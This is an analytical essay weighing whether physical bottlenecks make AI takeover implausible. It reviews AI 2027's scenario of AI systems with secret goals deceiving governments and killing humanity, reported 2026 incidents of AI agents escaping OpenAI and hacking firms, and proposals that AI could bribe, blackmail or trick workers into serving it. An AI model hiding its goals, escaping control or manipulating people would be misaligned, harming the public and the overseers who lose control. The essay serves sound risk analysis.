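*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had already described how AI might get past these barriers. It tells a story of the next several years with two endings, a hopeful "slowdown" and a "race" that kills almost everyone. The forecasters present it as an attempt at accurate prediction, though in November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

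In the race ending, AI systems with secret goals of their own win the trust of the American and Chinese governments. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI can direct factory construction without the usual regulations. Car plants switch to making robots, and production rises towards a million a month. The two countries arm themselves against each other until they agree on a peace treaty, which a jointly built system called Consensus-1 will enforce. Consensus-1 actually serves the disloyal AI systems on both sides. By 2030 its factories and solar panels have spread so far that the remaining people are in the way. It kills nearly all of them with secretly released biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

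*Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) uses this scenario as its main example of a common mistake. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer who has always assumed that superintelligence is possible, complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on how AI becomes brilliant and disloyal, followed by two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. In Kaveh's view, these scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough intruder could hack.

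Kaveh says AI safety researchers sometimes reason about superintelligence as if the world were a chessboard, where someone playing a much stronger opponent can be sure of losing without knowing how it will happen. But hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner. Kaveh also argues that no one could prepare a synchronised attack on the whole world without being caught.

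The chess comparison leaves out the important fact that both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who plays without a queen can lose to a good amateur, and an AI system without factories or soldiers starts at a much greater disadvantage.

Kaveh's essay has drawn little response so far, but *AI 2027* contains part of an answer. In the scenario, governments approve the factories, and people openly help to build them over time because they expect to benefit. The AI systems need to hide only their goals and their weapons, so Kaveh's point about detection applies much more to the final attack than to the build-up. The point about time is harder to answer. The scenario allows only two or three years between the first robot factories and a world where machines have covered the prairies, and Consensus-1's intelligence doesn't by itself show that robots and factories could multiply that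 quickly.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) makes a similar case from military experience. He sees three ways AI could get enough force to defeat a modern army: seizing existing weapons, manufacturing its own, or persuading or threatening leaders into ordering their troops not to fight. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 overseas bases, and it generally keeps its military equipment under guard and off the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

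An AI system could seize such an arsenal only if the military first replaced much of it with machines that AI can operate, and armies are slow to replace equipment. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler thinks each obstacle could be overcome, but that a takeover is improbable because so many unlikely things would all have to happen.

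That reasoning works when every step is necessary. If a takeover requires four independent steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding is about 6%. But seizing weapons, building them and talking soldiers out of fighting are alternatives. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 27%. The three aren't independent, though, since an AI system that was exceptionally good at persuasion would find all of them easier. Steckler gives strong reasons to think an AI system couldn't defeat today's army, but weaker reasons to think competing governments won't build an army it could defeat.

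### Chances to step in

Steckler adds that overcoming the physical obstacles would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to the danger. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already developed this idea in a 2023 *Noema* essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They point out that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat, and they think none of these applies to AI. People supply its energy, chips and raw materials, so it doesn't compete with them. It can't hunt, and its effect on the climate is up to the people who build data centres. A superintelligence would presumably try to preserve people, because it would understand that it needs them as much as they need the plants that produce oxygen.

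This would change only after the full automation of mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data-centre construction and cable-laying. Richards and his co-authors expect that to take a long time, because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each major step would be a "checkpoint" where people could reconsider. The essay objects to making human extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't call for an end to research on the subject.

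Dependence on people gives an AI system a reason to keep them alive, but only for as long as it needs them, and it doesn't determine who is in charge. An AI system that controlled governments and kept people working in its power plants would have taken over without killing anyone. The biological comparison is therefore a stronger argument against sudden extinction than against AI takeover in general.

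Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the same idea elsewhere. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI system that was wiping them out and turn it off, though he has since become more worried, mainly about misuse. Swoboda and his co-authors reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

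1. Before a superintelligence can threaten humanity, AI development has to pass several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include decisions about whether to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and switch it off if it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
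4. Therefore, people can prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity by making the right decisions.

Because the conclusion is only about what people can do, a critic who calls takeover scenarios implausible must also claim that people will notice when they reach a checkpoint, agree that it is dangerous, and act together. Swoboda and colleagues doubt all of this. It is hard to agree that a particular model is too dangerous to build, because new models often have abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for examining a model's inner workings sometimes give plausible but misleading explanations. Companies with money at stake also have an incentive to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems in 2023, no leading AI company joined in.

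They have even less faith in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is created. Such a system could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and hack into military networks. It could store copies of itself in many places and become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

This doesn't fully answer the *Noema* essay. Money and stolen passwords can redirect human industry but can't replace it. An AI system with a billion dollars still has to pay people to dig ore and repair power stations, and those people could in principle stop if they found a reason to.

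The checkpoint of full automation has a different weakness, which is that nobody decides to automate the whole economy. Thousands of companies each buy some robots because they are cheaper than workers, and each purchase looks reasonable by itself. Full automation works as a checkpoint only if some authority tracks the total and can halt it. Having many checkpoints also helps less than it seems to if a single cause, such as competition between companies or countries, makes people ignore all of them.

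Events in 2026 tested how quickly people notice AI agents escaping control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post on the first anniversary of the book of that name, recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. According to the post, the agents were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of that month, and in August it emerged that the problem had been much worse than the company's first announcements implied. The three writers campaign against building superintelligence, but they link to accounts by METR and by companies involved in the incidents.

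These events contradict the assumption that AI stays where people put it until someone deliberately lets it out. They do much less to weaken the claim that AI depends on human industry. Steckler, who wrote with the same incidents in mind, thinks they deserve serious concern but sees a large gap between breaking into computers and defeating an army.

A robot factory is also much easier to notice than a new ability inside a model, since it takes up land, draws power and needs deliveries. That makes physical checkpoints more promising than those that depend on understanding software, if people want to use them. In *AI 2027* everyone can see the factories, but both governments keep building because each fears falling behind.

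## The reply that physical limits delay the danger but do not remove it

Most AI risk researchers accept that mines, factories and power plants take time to build. They answer the charge that AI takeover is implausible by arguing that physical limits would only delay it. In their view, takeover would still happen if robots needed thirty years to multiply instead of the two or three that *AI 2027* allows.

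Four separate arguments support this reply. People will willingly build the physical base that AI needs. AI could take control while human workers still run everything. Whoever has the best software early on will direct the later build-up. Preparation takes so long that it has to begin well before the danger does.

### How long a delay?

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, who heads the leading AI company Anthropic, gives one of the clearest accounts of what intelligence can't do. It describes a hypothetical AI model that runs as millions of copies, is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The model has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

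Amodei expects five things to limit what greater intelligence can achieve. Experiments take time because cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, and being cleverer wouldn't help physicists much without particle-accelerator results. No one can predict chaotic systems far ahead. Laws and habits restrict what can be done. Physics also sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light. More intelligence helps little when the world is short of experiments or factories, just as hiring more pilots helps little when an air force has run out of planes.

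But he also thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of these obstacles. Suppose a drug project needs twenty experiments in a row and each takes a month. The project will take at least twenty months however fast the researchers think, but a better method might need only five experiments, or replace animals with cell cultures that give an answer in a week.

Of the five, only chaos and the laws of physics look permanent, and neither offers people much protection, because overthrowing a government does not require breaking physical laws. The other three are delays, and Amodei tries to estimate field by field how much AI could shorten them. In biology, he thinks, a large supply of talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as often as today. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one respondent asks how anyone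 could be confident that most of the bottlenecks cannot be sped up or avoided. Nobody could be confident of that, but this uncertainty shows only that the delay might be short.

Forecasters disagree widely about AI's effect on economic growth. In an October 2025 interview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin told Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, that forecasts run from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to total growth of 1,000% a year or more. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and an extra 0.3 points shortens that to about 30. At 1,000% a year it doubles in three and a half months.

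Cotra thinks the two camps rely on different stretches of history. People who expect slow change look at the last 150 years, when electricity, television and computers all arrived and growth in the richest countries stayed near 2%. They conclude that new technology keeps growth at 2%, and that AI will do the same. People who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years. Growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so it has increased about twentyfold. They explain this by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas made farming more productive, and the extra food supported more people. AI systems and robots that build more AI systems and robots would create a similar loop.

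Each camp also explains why it thinks the other is wrong. The slow camp says people have always predicted revolutions and underestimated practical difficulties. The fast camp says people always assume there will be bottlenecks, but the ones they name only explain why growth would be below 1,000%, not why it would be as low as 2% or even 10%. Cotra leans towards the fast camp and admits she may not describe the dispute impartially.

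The last 150 years are weaker evidence against much faster growth than they seem, because no technology of that period could replace workers in nearly every job. The longer historical record is inconclusive too, because the new feedback loop requires machines to do the physical work as well, and the critics doubt that this will happen soon. Growth of 10% a year would double the economy about every seven years, fast enough to transform the world within a working lifetime but slow enough for governments to see it happening.

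### People will build the machines because it pays

Governments approve the robot factories in *AI 2027*, but companies might build them for profit alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky expected people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because they would profit from it. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. Companies would put the copies to work, perhaps driving cars, operating robots and flying military drones. Even if the copies had hostile goals, they would mostly behave well while their numbers grew.

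Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think delay could even help an AI system take over. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that the later superintelligence arrives, the more robots will already exist for it to use. They think today's robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, and they expect that AI companies might hand it whole fleets, so it would not need to hack them.

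Employers do have reasons to automate. Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) describes Tesla's use of its humanoid Optimus robots for early factory tasks and Caterpillar's autonomous mining equipment. The Chinese companies Unitree and UBTECH are also making progress with humanoid robots. According to the article, widespread commercial use is expected between 2027 and 2029, but robots and factories take years to build and need a great deal of financing.

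Chip production is a harder case. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), a debate in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra argues that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, which gives the industry a strong reason to automate its factories and build more of them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but doubts that replacing workers is the way to build them. He assumes that machines already do most routine tasks, so automating the rest might save some salaries without producing many more chips.

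Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, argued more generally that chip-making is valuable enough to attract investment in automation, but AI also depends on thousands of less profitable suppliers, where the incentive to automate is weaker. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work without anyone designing a special machine for each obscure job, much as one language model now writes essays, holds conversations and answers history questions. If she is wrong, the market could automate most of the supply chain and leave people in the remaining jobs for a long time.

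Profit doesn't always prevail over caution, either. Amodei himself names nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but whose effect was greatly limited by regulation or misplaced fears. A country can do without supersonic airliners more easily than it can let a rival be first to automate weapons factories, so competition makes similar restraint less likely for AI. Restraint is still possible, particularly if the rivals can inspect each other's factories. The argument gives good reasons to expect people to build the physical base, but much weaker reasons to expect them to do so quickly or without conditions.

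### Taking control while people still do the work

Human rulers have always depended on other people to grow food and mine coal. If AI could rule in the same way, it could take over before robots can do this work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats human extinction and permanent disempowerment as outcomes that need separate arguments. People could permanently lose their influence over civilisation's future and still survive, perhaps even prosper.

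In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay about the dangers of AI, Amodei calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the idea that a country of AI geniuses could take over the world. He answers that AI could take over existing robots or speed up the development of new ones, and that it might not need a body, because people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* similarly argues that people already run factories, direct air traffic and even perform surgery from a distance, and that AI could do the same with suitable equipment.

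Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for help. They compare such a system to crime bosses who have run their organisations from prison. They also mention a language model that accidentally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, and the many users who demanded the return of ChatGPT-4o after OpenAI switched it off.

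These examples show that AI can influence people without having a body, but those people gave up very little. Going to a parade takes an evening, while working for years in a mine for a hostile machine is a much greater sacrifice and gives a worker many chances to change their mind. The comparison with crime bosses is closer, although they rely on loyal members outside who can punish anyone who disobeys.

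Karnofsky describes how AI systems might start building such an organisation. Human allies would rent servers and buy property for them, so that an "AI headquarters" looked like an ordinary business. The systems could use it to make money, recruit more people and develop weapons, until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. This requires far fewer helpers than running a civilisation, so the scenario explains how a takeover might start better than how AI systems would keep control.

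Cotra and Lee discuss what AI would need to hold lasting control. Lee accepts that an AI model could in principle run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. Human workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them exactly what to do. But he hopes that they wouldn't put up with it, and he thinks the system would need tens of millions of them. Cotra suspects that keeping today's AI running also takes roughly tens of millions of people. She argues that researchers should track how quickly that number falls, because once it reaches the thousands or hundreds, a small group of volunteers or prisoners could keep AI running.

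Risk researchers have studied historical cases in which a few outsiders gained control over many people. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, discussed three in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. All three fought wealthier and more populous empires and used local conflicts to gain allies. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* concludes that military takeover is largely diplomacy. A conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like the side others will choose, and each victory brings more allies for the next battle.

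Historians give those allies even more of the credit. An article from Oxford University Press (2021) cites Matthew Restall, who calls it a myth that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire alone. Tens of thousands of Mesoamericans took part as guides, translators and warriors. This makes the conquest a better example of rule through other people than of a tiny force winning through superior ability. The Tlaxcaltecs had their own reasons to fight, having been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and AI would need human allies with similarly strong reasons.

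Spanish rule in Mexico lasted three centuries while Indigenous people did most of the work, so dependence on a conquered population doesn't guarantee that control will be brief. But Spain could send soldiers, settlers and priests across the Atlantic, whereas AI without robots would have to recruit all its enforcers from the population it controlled.

Why people would keep cooperating depends on the kind of takeover. Workers can be deceived about a secret project, but they would know if a system openly ran the world. Wages work as long as people trust the money and can buy things with it. Threats work only if police or soldiers will carry them out, and they could refuse too. The most plausible explanation may be that refusing is dangerous for one person and effective only if millions do it together. Dictators have long relied on this. AI that could read everyone's messages would be better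 than any of them at stopping people from organising, though people do sometimes overthrow dictators.

The length of time that AI needs the workers' cooperation also matters a lot. Suppose the workers have a 5% chance of breaking free each year. AI that needs them for five years would have about a 77% chance of keeping control throughout, but only about an 8% chance if it needs them for fifty. The real yearly figure could be much higher or lower, and would probably change over time, but a slow build-up of robots makes this kind of takeover harder as well as delaying it.

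Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI's period of dependence on people to end badly. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* they argue that people would only slow a superintelligence down, as a human partner now makes the best chess programs play worse. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* compares people to horses, most of which were replaced once machines could do their work. If that is right, the workers would be building their own replacements, and anyone who understood this would have a strong reason to stop. An AI system would have to keep them from understanding it, or convince them that it would treat them well afterwards.

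### Does an early lead last?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three feedback loops in which AI improves AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and, together with robots, building more chips. The software loop will probably speed up first because it can run on existing computers and doesn't have to wait for new factories. A company or AI system that gained a lead at that stage might then decide how everyone else's factories and robots developed.

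Whether a small lead grows depends on the kind of growth. If two companies double their abilities every year and one is a month ahead, the ratio between them never changes. Cotra points out that this is no longer true when growth itself keeps speeding up, as in the hyperbolic models that Thorstad criticises. In the simplest such model, ability at time t is

ability = c / (T − t)

where c is a constant and T is the date on which the curve would reach infinity. If the second company follows the same curve but is d months behind, the ratio between the leader and its rival is

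1 + d / (T − t)

A leader with a one-month lead gains almost all of its advantage at the very end. It is only 8% ahead with a year to go, twice as capable with a month to go, and about five times as capable with a week to go.

But Forethought expects all three loops to level off eventually, possibly because diminishing returns or regulation slow them long before they reach physical limits. The early lead matters much less if progress levels off before the gap has grown, or if the leader can't use its advantage before others catch up.

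Cotra also doubts that the lead would be large. She expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when AI begins to automate much of AI research, because none of them seems to have a lasting advantage. Competition would then push them to sell their best models instead of keeping them secret. She is very uncertain about what would happen after that.

A lead in software is also easier to lose than a lead in factories, since a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use those four years to gain permanent control over the Soviet Union. A superintelligence might use such a period more ruthlessly or more skilfully. But it would still have to turn its software lead into chip factories, power plants or weapons, which would normally take years and require the cooperation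 of people who could also help its rivals.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could perhaps do without robots if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. A lead of a few weeks could then be decisive, but only if the system could invent an entirely new technology almost immediately. The limits on experiments that Amodei describes also apply to that work.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies wouldn't protect people if the AI systems on all sides cooperated against them. But he assumes this cooperation in order to ask whether the systems could win. Systems from competing developers might have different goals and inform on each other. Without the shortcut, an early lead in software lasts only if people keep building what the leader wants, or if other AI systems help it. The argument from software therefore needs the same account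 of human cooperation as the argument for a takeover without robots.

### Why a delay could be a reason to start

Risk researchers also point out that safety measures are physical and take time to produce. Cotra gives the example of stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment against engineered diseases. AI may become able to design a dangerous virus, and even a good defence against it, before it can help anyone manufacture the defence. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger may then have good plans but no stockpiles.

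The same problem affects AI companies' safety plans. Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind intend to use AI increasingly to make later AI systems safe. She supports the idea, but fears that companies under pressure from competitors won't put enough of their AI workers on the problem. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety. She thinks the most important period could last just twelve months, and wants society to stretch it to ten years or more.

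On this view, physical limits would be welcome. Cotra observes that people who worry about AI often expect it to transform society within a few years and want to slow it down to about ten. People who want faster progress often expect the change to take 50 or 100 years and hope to shorten it to 35. Wiblin adds that the two groups may want fairly similar speeds and push in opposite directions only because their expectations differ. If the critics are right that mines and factories will slow AI down, the world will get much of the extra time that risk researchers are asking for.

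However, a delay alone isn't a reason to start now. If a vaccine stockpile took five years to build and everyone knew the danger was fifty years away, waiting would make sense, because the vaccines would expire and later researchers would know more about the threat. Starting early makes sense when nobody knows whether the danger is five years away or fifty. Starting early also makes more sense for measures that are useful in any case, such as protection against pandemics, than for technical work on AI systems whose design nobody can yet predict.

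Dan Williams takes a middle position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He examines three predictions: AI will soon automate the research that improves it, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He is sceptical of their speed and scale. Change might be slower than they suggest, and superintelligence might be weaker and more uneven. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments do not undermine the direction of the predictions.

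Williams also argues that sceptics can't be confident even about the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won one in July 2025. He published his essay the same week a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Because he knows of no decisive sceptical argument, he concludes that governments and the public should take seriously the possibility that the people he affectionately calls "crazy" are right.

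That is a good reason to prepare, but Williams's distinction supports the rest of the risk researchers' reply less than it might seem to. Physical limits could remove some of the danger, rather than just postpone it, if they restrict scale as well as speed. If AI kept improving but never became able to outmanoeuvre the governments and companies that control its power supply, the predictions would be right about the direction of change, but AI would still not take over. Even rapid progress in mathematics is poor evidence about whether tens of millions of workers would obey a machine.

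## Is the neglect real, and does talk of superintelligence cause it?

Cotra, Amodei and Karnofsky have all written about factories, robots or the workers AI would need, so not every risk researcher ignores the physical world. Critics can still argue that such work is rare, and that the fascination with superintelligence is the reason. Reading papers and research agendas can show whether it is rare, but finding the reason takes evidence about public opinion, laws and budgets, which is much harder to get.

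### What a review of 81 papers can show

The main evidence of neglect is the review by Bareis and colleagues. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for works that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI, or that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, read the abstracts of the rest and kept 110 papers for closer reading. They then dropped 29 that didn't meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 and filled in a coding sheet.

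One of their questions was which background conditions the papers discussed, meaning the material, institutional and economic circumstances behind AI, such as investment, the political climate, and access to chips, training data and server farms. They concluded that almost none of the papers did justice to any of these. They named two exceptions besides Thorstad's paper on the limits to growth, but neither is about physical limits. Singler examines the stories people tell about an AI apocalypse. Leggett compares runaway AI to the market economy, which Leggett sees as already a machine with the single goal of earning a return on capital.

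The review's selection criteria made this striking result likely. It included only papers that were mainly about existential risk, so it would have excluded a forty-page engineering paper on chip supply with one paragraph on extinction. But it included philosophical papers on whether AI systems could suffer and a proposal to build humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs".

The review's reliance on academic databases matters even more. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to meet higher standards of argument, though they cite earlier reviewers who found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Epoch AI, Forethought and the AI Futures Project publish mostly on their own websites, so the review misses most of the research on chips, power and robots. Its coverage also ends about six months before *AI 2027* appeared. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge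 that the databases leave out some views, but they mainly mean those of critics who publish elsewhere.

Bareis and colleagues also set out to read the papers critically, looking for what the authors had left out. They call some of the omissions "strategic ignorance", meaning that authors leave out whatever would complicate the future they want to describe. Their method can't test this. Ordinary specialisation would explain the same pattern, since a philosopher who asks whether an AI system would resist being switched off has no particular reason to discuss copper. They don't report how many papers mention energy, chips or workers, and they have no comparison group, so papers on biased algorithms might mention copper just as rarely.

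The review does support a narrower criticism. Some of the papers predict a sudden, unstoppable explosion of intelligence. How fast that could happen depends on the supply of chips and electricity, so any paper that makes the prediction without considering supply has a gap in its argument. For most of the other papers, the silence is weak evidence of anything.

### What the safety agendas cover

Research agendas are a better guide to what a field thinks it should study. The broadest is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. In the first edition, Bengio (2025) and 95 other experts gave about eleven pages to environmental risks, ten to loss of control over AI, and nine to the labour market.

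The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has no environmental section. It narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and also dropped bias, privacy and copyright. It kept the labour market, but as something AI might disrupt, which is a different subject from the miners, electricians and data workers AI depends on.

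The report no longer covers the damage done by generating electricity, but it still discusses energy and chips because a shortage of either could slow AI down. In one of its scenarios for 2030, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up, progress slows partly because hardware, natural resources and energy run short. One of the main gaps in current knowledge it lists is whether power generation and chip manufacturing can keep pace with AI.

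Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other assessments, including one by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) has a section on security, systems and environmental implications. Dividing the work this way is sensible for a subject like carbon emissions, which specialists can study without knowing much about loss of control. It works less well for the argument that a deteriorating planet would make AI harder to oversee, because that argument connects the two subjects and each group of experts can reasonably assume the other will study the connection.

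Critics fault the Singapore Consensus for leaving out energy and materials. The omission is not very surprising, because the document is an agenda for technical work on AI systems. It sorts research priorities into assessing the risks of these systems, building trustworthy ones, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It remains a standard reference, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it.

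Other safety researchers define the field more broadly. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) includes a section on environmental risks, which cites an International Monetary Fund projection that AI could add about 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2025 and 2030. That is less than 1% of global fossil fuel emissions over such a period. Resources are easier to leave off a safety agenda where the water supply is reliable, and the section notes that nearly 230 million Africans already face water scarcity.

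A large survey also suggests that AI experts take environmental harm seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and can then revise. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, both if governments and companies carried on as they were and if they took cost-effective precautions.

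With precautions, the average estimate for environmental harm was 12%, the same as for dangerous AI capabilities and for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and higher than the 9% for AI systems with the wrong goals. Without precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, so the experts seem to think precautions would reduce that risk substantially. They thought environmental harm would be harder to reduce. One wrote that large models and their infrastructure would keep consuming energy and straining resources.

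These percentages need careful interpretation because a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. The experts also estimated only the risks they knew about, so the 12% comes from people with some expertise in environmental harm, who may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI experts give the environment no thought.

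It does fit a narrower version of the critics' complaint. Like the African agenda and the first edition of Bengio's report, it treats the environment as something that AI damages. None of the 24 risks describes how a damaged environment could make AI more dangerous. The experts touched on AI's dependence on the environment in one place. They judged that companies providing computing power and data were barely vulnerable to most of the risks, with environmental harm one of the few exceptions.

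### What risk researchers admit

Some researchers who study physical limits agree that too few people do. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) splits the usual forecast into two claims. The first is that AI systems will become far better than human researchers soon after they automate AI research. The second is that large numbers of these systems could then build molecular machines or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a couple of years. Epoch AI's researchers consider the first claim quite plausible, but they complain that almost nobody has worked out how hard these technologies are to build, which leaves no good way to judge the second.

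They suggest choosing one technology and defining it exactly, then stating how many AI systems there are, how fast they work and what machinery they control, before estimating how long the job would take. They know of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. Earlier work comes close, such as Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation of what it would take to send self-copying probes to other galaxies, but that calculation didn't specify what AI would contribute.

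Epoch AI's researchers expect the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They reply that studying a billion AI systems only as good as the best human experts would be enough. If those systems could build a dangerous technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too.

If the expert-level systems failed, smarter ones might still succeed, so such a study could confirm a danger more easily than rule one out. Epoch AI's researchers say a negative result would at least show people what they disagree about. They also cite successful predictions from the past, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and gunpowder could not, made 41 years before a rocket got there. They admit that they picked their examples to make the point and that the failures might look much worse.

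Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 podcast episode, makes a similar admission about what its researchers call the industrial explosion, which is very fast growth in physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why it gets about 1% of the attention that the intelligence explosion does. The 1% is a guess, and nobody has tried to measure the actual share. Researchers also tend to think their own subject deserves more attention, and Epoch AI's essay ends by inviting readers to take up the work.

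Still, both admissions support Kaveh's complaint that extinction scenarios are vague about the physical world. If nobody has estimated how hard the crucial technologies are to develop, neither risk researchers nor critics should be confident about whether AI would take two years or fifty to develop them.

The ecological critics get less support from Epoch AI and Forethought, which want better estimates of what machines could build and how quickly. Someone could answer their questions without learning anything about failing harvests, the pay of data workers, or whether a government can supervise AI during a drought. So the neglect is uneven. Risk researchers study chips and electricity in some detail but do little work on how hard new technologies are to build. Hardly any of them study how environmental decline would affect people's control over AI.

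### The distraction argument

Interest in superintelligence has probably drawn more of researchers' attention to chips and electricity. To estimate how soon superintelligence could arrive, forecasters have to ask how many chips there will be and what will power them. If talk of superintelligence causes researchers to neglect anything, it is more likely the harm that AI's physical infrastructure already does to people.

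In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the same criticism in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for *Noema*, and extends it to the labour and energy behind AI. He argues that company heads who warn of extinction while racing to build superintelligence make themselves look indispensable and turn practical disputes about accountability into abstract puzzles about controlling a future machine.

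O'Sullivan's best example is content moderation. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse and sexual violence so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. They earn a fraction of Silicon Valley pay, and many suffer psychological trauma. O'Sullivan calls these workers the hidden labour force behind "AI safety" and says that discussions of AI ethics seldom mention them.

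O'Sullivan says that when people object to the electricity AI uses, companies answer that a future AI could solve climate change. This is an excuse rather than a case of lost attention, and it would be a bad one even if nobody were distracted. But it relies on hope about superintelligence, whereas most of his essay attacks fear of it. A researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to promise that it will fix the climate. The companies that express both hope and fear are a fairer target than the researchers who express only fear.

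O'Sullivan also argues that lawmakers have turned towards hypothetical dangers, but he gives no figures for how much attention or money has moved. He says that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its firmest duties on developers of very large models, but this example was out of date because President Trump had already revoked the order in January 2025. He also mentions the European Union's AI Act, though he grants that it tries to regulate present harms and devotes only a section to anticipated ones. His strongest example is Britain, which he says set up a taskforce on extreme risks.

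Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the distraction argument precisely enough to test it. Their version runs roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.
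2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
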